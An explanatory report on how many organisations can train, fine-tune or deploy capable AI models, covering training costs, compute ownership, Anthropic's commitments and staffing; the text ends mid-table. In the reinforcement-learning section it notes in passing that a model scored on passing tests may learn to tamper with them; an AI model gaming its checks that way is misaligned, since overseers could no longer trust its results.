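# Barriers to building AI models: how many people can train, fine-tune or deploy a capable one

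## The claim and the five ways to build an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts to fit very large amounts of data. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps by operating other software. A few companies build the strongest models, and far more people and firms build products with them.

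Writers on AI governance often reason from that contrast. They argue that only a few organisations have the staff and computing power to develop a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its time, and that most AI agents in use are existing models with light customisation. If both are true, new capability originates with a few organisations even though its use is very wide. A regulator who watched a handful of companies would then see most new capabilities early, and a flaw in one popular model would turn up in many products at once. New risk may also originate with those few organisations, but people can add risk to a model after its developer has finished with it, and how much they can add depends on how they build their systems.

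### How a language model comes to exist

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. There is more than one way to build an AI system only because the work can be divided like this.

Developers begin by collecting text, images and other data and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model, which is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model receives a passage and predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, and for a leading model it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The result is a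 base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce many attempts and reinforce the ones that score well (reinforcement learning). The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts this stage's earlier share at roughly 1 per cent of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) and cites industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent by 2025.

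The developer then decides how to release the model. Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and customers pay to have their software send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). The developer can monitor that traffic, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (its weights), run them on their own hardware and modify them. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

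With either form of release, someone has to write a scaffold to turn the model into an agent. A scaffold is ordinary code that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. It sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a file system. The model outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it, and the scaffold carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop continues until the task is done or a limit stops it. In the simplest case, the builder does no training, so the model's weights never change.

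### Five routes

Someone who wants a working AI system can start at several points in this process. The later they start, the more of the work others have already done.

| Route | Starting point | What the builder must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a frontier model | Raw data | The largest computing clusters of the day and a research staff that can invent methods as well as apply them |
| 2. Train a near-frontier model with less compute | Raw data, other developers' methods and often their models' outputs | A large cluster, though perhaps a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and researchers who can make up part of the difference |
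| 3. Train a smaller model from scratch | Raw data | A modest number of chips, a clean dataset and working knowledge of training code |
| 4. Fine-tune an existing model | Open weights, or a vendor's fine-tuning service | Examples or checkable tasks that show the wanted behaviour, and some chip time |
| 5. Build an agent around an existing model | An API or open weights | Instructions, tools and a scaffold, which may itself come ready-made |

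The Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI are the usual examples of route 2. One of their methods is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation requires an existing stronger model, it cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Route 2 therefore depends on route 1 more than the phrase "from raw data" suggests.

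Fine-tuning, route 4, means training an existing model further to adapt it. *SERA* (2026) presents a family of coding agents from the research institute Ai2, with training code and 200,000 recorded work sessions released so that small laboratories could train such agents themselves. The release is also meant for companies that want to fit a model to their private code without sending that code to an outside provider.

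Route 5 can require even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a business user of HubSpot's Breeze product makes an agent by filling in the fields of a prompt template. The software selects the underlying model, which is always one of OpenAI's. The user has built an agent in every ordinary sense but may not know which model runs it.

The routes are less distinct in practice than in the table. *iCoder-27B* (2026) started from an existing model, Qwen3.6-27B, which puts the work on route 4. But it used extensive post-training and reports coding results competitive with much larger open models and with leading proprietary ones. A route 4 model can therefore be close to the frontier in one field while remaining ordinary in others. Companies also combine routes. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding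 agent that runs on them.

### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Many people assert the first premise, but their counts differ. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing about which companies a law should cover, put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Fortune (2026) writes that a handful of laboratories in the United States and China dominate development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, likewise attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful" in its data collection *Leading AI companies*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the lowest figure, "three, maybe four" players, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was forecasting where the industry will settle, by analogy with cloud computing, where entry takes a great deal of capital and expertise. His own company would be among the survivors, though Fortune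 reported that he has also said he is uncomfortable with the concentration of power.

The closest to a direct statement of the second premise is Staufer and colleagues' finding that almost all of 30 prominent agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a similar result for 17 of 20 case studies. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models should take over much of the work in agents, but it too describes the typical agent as sending its requests to a large general model on someone else's servers.

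Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the fullest version of the inference. They expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on computing, and conclude that oversight of those developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". In the interview, Amodei likewise proposed beginning with safeguards at the limited number of companies that exist now. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can concentrate on a few models, but that an outage, a price rise or a lapse in safety at one developer affects everyone who builds on its models.

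There are several objections to the claim. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also reports that the number of developers with a model on the "economic frontier", the best quality available at a given price, rose from 2 to 8 in about three years, and that no model stays there for more than a few months. Patel suggested to Amodei that the ability to build and run AI systems is spreading extremely fast. MIT Sloan quotes Lynch, one of its researchers, who regards scale as a short-term advantage and expects that "lots of people will have access to really strong models", which would make oversight harder.

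The OECD's numbers weaken the first premise less than they seem to. The count of 47 includes every developer of a language model for cognitive tasks, however far behind, and a cheap model of middling quality can be on the economic frontier. The brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic". The field is narrower when judged on capability alone. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

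Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the first premise but raise a more awkward problem. They think the capabilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run the system, as well as from the model. If they are right, "light customisation" describes how little effort the builder made and is not a reliable guide to how much the result can do. They still want the law to focus on large developers, because they consider a company a steadier target than a model. But inferring that there are few sources of risk because there are few developers requires evidence about what routes 4 and 5 can add.

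### The moving frontier and the fixed level

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing who can reach the frontier, which moves every few months, with who can reach a fixed capability level, such as the performance of a particular older model. Amodei's "three, maybe four" is about the frontier, while Lynch's remark about really strong models is mostly about a fixed level, so both could be right.

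Pilz and colleagues make the distinction precise, adapting an idea that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had worked out for training data. They write the performance *p* of a model as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money invested in training compute. The function *f*ₕ converts money into arithmetic operations, at whatever hardware costs at the time, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, given the algorithms of the time. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise from year to year. Hold the investment fixed and performance goes up, which is the performance effect. Hold performance fixed and the investment it requires goes down, which is the access effect. The second can be fast. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test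 every nine months.

The paper's example involves three builders and a Capability X that appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At the start, nobody can train such a model. After one round of improvements the largest investor can, after another a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual can. By then, the same improvements that widened access have taken the largest investor well past X, so it keeps its lead and has found capabilities that nobody else has.

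This simple version wrongly assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that improvements reach everyone equally and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The biggest developers have raised their spending faster than the rest and publish less about their methods, both of which extend their lead. The lead shrinks when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost nothing left to gain while others caught up.

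The last assumption matters most here, because a builder who downloads an open-weight model has reached that model's level without training anything. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests of capability. Many more people can therefore obtain a model at last year's level than can train one.

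None of this makes frontier models cheaper. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht gives the example of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first offered only to selected companies. Leicht writes that Mythos-level capability might be very cheap a year later, but Mythos 2 will not necessarily cost less than Mythos. Someone who needs a certain task done can wait for the price to fall, but waiting does not help someone who has to match a rival or an attacker that has the newest model.

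### What it takes to be able to build

An organisation "can" take one of the routes if it has the money, the access to chips and the skill all at once. Counting organisations that have any one of these gives too high a number.

Competing at the frontier takes access to chips and engineering skill as well as money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats computing power as the biggest factor in who competes there, and notes that American export controls hold back Chinese developers, who have had to consider smuggled chips or rented capacity abroad. Pilz and colleagues call training at large scale a sophisticated engineering challenge that requires talented researchers, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, made inefficient use of their computing power. Amodei made the same point about new entrants, saying that an investor with enormous capital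 would still be betting on the ability to do everything the incumbents have learned to do.

Routes 4 and 5 require less of all three, but a builder on either route can use only the models that developers choose to release or sell. Leicht expects access to the newest models to narrow because developers fear misuse and distillation, computing power is scarce, and the American government may want a say in who gets them.

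Skill may be the first requirement to ease, though anyone using an AI agent to build a model would still need the chips. In the *iCoder-27B* project, an AI agent led the post-training, building the training tasks and running each stage on a cluster. Human experts had first written down their working procedures for it, with reusable code, and the agent started from a finished base model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent could manage a frontier pre-training run. Amodei's one counter-argument to a market of three or four companies is that if AI models can produce AI models, the ability to make them could spread through the whole economy.

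## What a frontier training run costs and who has the computing power

The easiest part of a frontier developer's computing bill to estimate is the final training run, the one that produces the released model. A rule of thumb gives its size:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The unit for these operations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, in which case only that fraction counts.)

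### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It falls well short of 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

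Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 80 million chip-hours and costs $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Finishing in 100 days requires some 33,000 chips working together.

The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions. Denain and Wu take 15 to 35 per cent as a plausible range for utilisation in pre-training and $1.50 to $3 as a plausible range for price, which gives the following costs for the same run:

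| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 100 days | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | 33,000 | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 25% | 112 million | 47,000 | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 15% | 187 million | 78,000 | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |

The highest cost is nearly five times the lowest, for an identical model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, had risen by about 30 per cent between the start of the year and May. That would raise the $160 million cost to roughly $209 million. Training with less precise numbers lowers the cost, because a chip can process more of them per second. At the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for eight-bit numbers, the example costs about $105 million,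 provided utilisation stays the same.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because generating the model's attempts uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put utilisation at this stage at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Each operation costs three and a half times as much at 10 per cent utilisation as at 35 per cent. As developers move more of their training into this stage, FLOP counts become a less reliable guide to cost.

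The formula gives a plausible estimate for one model whose training cost is roughly public. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which comes to $58 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Amodei has said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". This is a loose check, since Epoch AI inferred the FLOP figure from the model's benchmark scores.

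### The final run is the smaller part of the bill

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute is the computing power used for this work and for the final runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

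That was one company in one year, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing. Denain and Wu were also able to study two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the newer name of Zhipu AI), after both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Over the four quarters studied, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final runs for models that each company released over four quarters starting one quarter later, reasoning that a company pays for the research some months before the release.

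Denain and Wu calculated the cost of each run from Epoch AI's FLOP estimates and the formula above. Neither company publishes its utilisation or the price it pays, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). Each draw used the same utilisation for every pre-training run and the same price for every model, because they think these depend more on the market or the period than on the particular model.

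Final training runs took an estimated 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. These estimates are very uncertain, especially MiniMax's, because the final run of its video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 per cent (90 per cent interval 6.4 to 23.5), but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3 per cent. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so at all three companies final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

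None of the three companies used most of its R&D compute for final runs, and although three is a small sample, they differ greatly in size and business model. If a developer's only final run in a year were the $160 million one in the example, its total R&D computing bill would be about $710 million at MiniMax's ratio, $1.3 billion at Z.ai's and $1.7 billion at OpenAI's. A developer that copies others might need less exploration. Denain and Wu found inconclusive evidence for this, since MiniMax fits the idea and Z.ai does not.

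The compute used in the final training run can fall from one model to the next while the total compute used in development rises. GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

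### How the cost has grown

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough history of these costs. It covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Its main estimate for each run is the value that the chips, servers and network equipment lost during training, plus the electricity. The hardware's value starts at its purchase price and falls by about 28 per cent a year. On this basis, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Costs at the frontier had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

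As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with public rental prices. The growth rate barely changed, at 2.5-fold a year, but the individual costs were about twice as high. They trust the lower figures more, because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates. The $160 million in the worked example is based on rental prices, so a developer with its own chips might put the cost nearer $80 million.

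That developer would have had to buy the chips first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times what they count toward the cost of the training run. At the same ratio, the hardware for the worked example would cost about $1.6 billion. This figure is very rough because the ratio depends on how long the run lasts and how old the chips are. The hardware keeps most of its value afterwards and can be used for other models, but someone has to put up the money before training starts.

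Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, research and engineering staff 29 to 49 per cent (including pay in shares) and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. Energy may be a bigger obstacle than its cost suggests, because a developer also has to find a site with enough power.

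The hardware share may be too low for today's developers. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a project uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that total R&D spending on compute is 4 to 10 times the cost of final runs. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the second also includes general research and abandoned models, but a company has to pay for those too if it wants to stay at the frontier.

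Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected the most expensive announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The largest training run on record would now cost roughly that much. Our World in Data, a publisher of research data, reported on December 2, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, had the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the worked example's assumptions, such a run would cost $1.5 billion at rental prices, or perhaps $750 million on owned hardware.

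OpenAI's actual bill could be lower, because newer chips do more work for the money, or higher, because of any reinforcement learning in the total. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and it used Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell systems. The same number of H800s would have taken more than ten months.

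Only 19 months earlier, in February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's database trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch projected that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Some runs may be larger than GPT-6 Astra's, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. None of the seven largest runs listed is Anthropic's.

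Company accounts are a better guide to what staying at the frontier costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. That is about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers over the same period, and about as much as Epoch AI estimates the company spent on everything in 2025. If Denain and Wu's ratios still apply, a developer that does one $1.5 billion final run a year would need $7 billion to $16 billion for R&D compute. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend more than that in a year.

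### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It converts every type of chip into the equivalent number of H100s. The last column below divides the central estimates by 16 million, Epoch AI's main figure for the H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of that year.

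| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The worked example would use a small share of the computing power of any of the five companies. Its 33,000 chips are about 2 per cent of OpenAI's capacity and 5 per cent of SpaceXAI's. With so much spare capacity, these companies can run large experiments and train several models at once while still serving their users. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers.

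Together, the five had about 38 per cent of the world's working AI chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that their share was probably under half. The worldwide total is uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million would be in operation if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. If the total was 12 million, the five would have had about half.

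The finding complicates the first premise, because computing power is less concentrated than the ability to train frontier models. Smaller language-model developers and firms that run open-weight models probably use some of the remaining capacity. Much of it is not used for chatbots. The systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed are also large AI models, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought these systems used about half of Meta's AI computing.

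OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company, and Meta owns about a tenth, but each has to divide its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of the business. About half of Google's computing power goes to its cloud division, which also serves outside customers. SpaceXAI built its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of the first one, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. A company can therefore be at the frontier while owning hardly any chips, and some chip owners may do better by renting theirs to a competitor.

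The hardware is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The gap between the largest sites is wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of energy.

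In May 2026 xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. If it has reached that, Horinger, at seven per cent of the size, has close to 100,000, which in theory is enough for three runs like the worked example at once. The shortage is likely to be a bigger problem when a developer wants to attempt a run ten times larger, or to test many ideas before choosing one.

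### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A leading developer also has to make commitments years ahead. Anthropic disclosed its contracts on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.

Press accounts of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Of this, $417 billion is for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic later amended the filing, and the November 10 version lists $900.9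 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

These totals cover up to two decades and pay for serving customers as well as for research, so none of them is the price of a model. The sum due soonest, the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, is easier to interpret. It is about seven times the company's estimated total spending in 2025.

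Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not its customers keep buying, and many of them can cut their usage or leave at short notice. It could take that risk because its revenue had reached $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. A newcomer with no revenue would have to find suppliers or investors willing to accept the same promise to pay.

### Whether a newcomer can rent its way in

Developers can reach the frontier on rented hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and MiniMax relied on cloud services for all of its R&D compute. Companies that rent out chips as a business own well over a million H100-equivalents. Many large firms and governments could afford $160 million for a training run, or even the $1.7 billion that goes with it at OpenAI's ratio.

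The difficulty is getting suitable chips when they are needed. A large run needs tens of thousands of them, linked by a fast network and available continuously for months, so the same number spread across several providers is a poor substitute. Newcomers have to compete with the leading companies for such clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic have been signing large contracts with several providers, and Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher prices of early 2026.

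Established AI companies also pay high prices for computing capacity at short notice. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of short-term computing moved the company from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue that quarter to absorb the cost.

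Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply computing power to AI developers but also develop their own AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". They have invested heavily in Anthropic and buy its models, which gives them reasons to keep it supplied, but a newcomer would start without those ties. Anthropic is trying to become less dependent by leasing capacity in data centres that partners will set up for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

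Epoch AI has made a deliberately simple projection of how much computing power the leading companies will leave for others. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that their use quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI doubts that the chip industry could sustain such growth for long unless the economy grew much faster.

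Even on that projection, newcomers would have more computing power to rent for some time. The world total grows about fifteenfold over the first two and a half years, so the capacity outside the two companies grows more than tenfold even though their share doubles. A newcomer that wants 33,000 chips should find them more easily, so renting can bring in developers who aim for a fixed capability level, such as that of the record run of early 2025. Renting helps much less at the frontier, because a newcomer trying to match OpenAI's fleet falls further behind and would have to commit to billions of dollars of computing every year before knowing whether its models will sell.

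A newcomer also pays for every hour that its rented chips sit idle. In the worked example, the training run costs over $200 million more at 15 per cent utilisation than at 35 per cent, and the utilisation a developer achieves depends largely on its engineers.

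## The staff a frontier developer needs

Besides the engineers who keep a cluster busy, a frontier developer needs people to prepare the data, design the pre-training, run the reinforcement learning and test the result. A new developer can learn much of this work from published papers, but has to rediscover the rest by experiment or hire someone who has done it before.

### What each team knows

Chips in a large cluster fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the 33,000-chip run in the worked example would stop roughly every hour and a half. The chips work in step, so one failure usually halts all of them, and the idle cluster costs $66,000 an hour. Engineers limit the damage by saving the model's state regularly and by writing software that finds the faulty machine,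 swaps it out and restarts the run. Meta's Llama 3 team needed major manual work only three times. Two years earlier, the Meta team that trained OPT-175B on 992 chips had to restart by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. Both accounts are public, but a newcomer still has to build tools for its own chips and network.

Data teams decide what the model trains on and in what proportions. Their mistakes are hard to see. If test questions slip into the training data, scores go up and the developer believes the model has improved. If a filter is too strict, it removes rare material the model needed, and nobody notices until much later. Researchers have published large datasets with the code used to filter them, but the leading companies seldom disclose their data mixtures or how they generate synthetic data.

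Pre-training researchers can't afford to test every idea at full size, so they train small models with and without a change and extrapolate. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, or make it worse, and an inexperienced team may discover this only after spending most of its budget. Training can also become unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The OPT-175B team dealt with this by restarting from an earlier saved state and making smaller adjustments to the weights.

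In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss is also useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but that laboratories rarely share such data. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. A newcomer can now estimate how far behind it is, though only roughly, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. The curves do not show which changes to the model or the data reduced the loss.

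Reinforcement learning depends on environments, which are practice settings that give the model a task, some tools and an automatic score. The score has to be designed carefully, because a model scored only on whether its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. A newcomer can buy environments too, but finding out which ones improve a model, and how much computing power to spend on each, is much harder because developers mostly keep that information to themselves.

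Evaluation is partly a research tool, because a developer has to measure small improvements reliably to tell which experiments worked. Companies keep some of their best tests private because published questions tend to end up in training data. Safety staff look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the model's safeguards. A developer can skip much of this safety work and still build a very capable model, so a shortage of safety staff may make a newcomer more dangerous without keeping it from the frontier.

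Anthropic's handling of an outside audit suggests that it values unpublished knowledge highly. The evaluation group METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It has a commercial reason to be over-cautious, but it evidently thinks competitors do not already know what it redacted.

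### Counting the people

Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). OpenAI's number is less certain. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000. The journalist Palazzolo still gave roughly 4,500 in a chart of OpenAI's leadership last updated in July, so either the hiring had hardly begun or that figure was out of date.

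No headcount is available for Google DeepMind, but Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, from September 2025, showed that it had considerably more staff than OpenAI or Anthropic. CNBC reported in October 2025 that Meta Superintelligence Labs had just under 3,000 people left after cutting about 600 jobs. Among smaller developers, the forecasting firm FutureSearch estimates that the American start-up Reflection AI has roughly 320 staff. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents.

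| Developer | Staff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 (September 2026) | Whole company |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 (July 2026) | Whole company |
| Google DeepMind | More than OpenAI or Anthropic (September 2025) | AI division of a larger firm |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Just under 3,000 (October 2025) | AI division of a larger firm |
| Z.ai | Nearly 900 (June 2025) | Whole company, about three-quarters in research and development |
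| MiniMax | Just under 400 (September 2025) | Whole company, about three-quarters in research and development |
| Reflection AI | About 320 (2026) | Whole company |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees do support jobs that Google would not count as AI work. An AI division's headcount can also omit people elsewhere in the firm who work on AI. Companies also differ in what they outsource. xAI had 27 openings for human data work in March 2026, while its competitors tended to leave such work to contractors or advertise it less openly.

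Researchers alone are harder to count. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. If the existing staff had the same mix, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. Both numbers are probably too low, because a company expanding its sales force has a larger share of sales jobs among its openings than among its staff, and many people who work on training may count as engineers. Even so, they suggest that a count of all employees greatly overstates how many people it takes to make a model.

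The contributor lists in many technical reports offer another measure of staff size. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model names about 200 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000. These lists can overstate the number of people needed to train a model because they include other staff, so Gemini did not necessarily take fifteen times as many. DeepSeek's list has separate headings for data annotation and for business and compliance, and OpenAI's list for GPT-4 credits people for legal work, communications and pricing. The lists can also be too short, because they may omit contractors and people who built the tools years earlier. DeepSeek's is also out of date. According to Hale (2026), in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, the company wanted to at least double the size of every department.

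### What staff cost and where they go

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three developers. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025. They do not separate staff from other costs, so $2.9 billion is an upper limit on its staff costs.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Staff | Staff share | R&D compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 30% | 42% |
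| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | $48 million | 15% | 45% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | $72 million | 23% | 59% |

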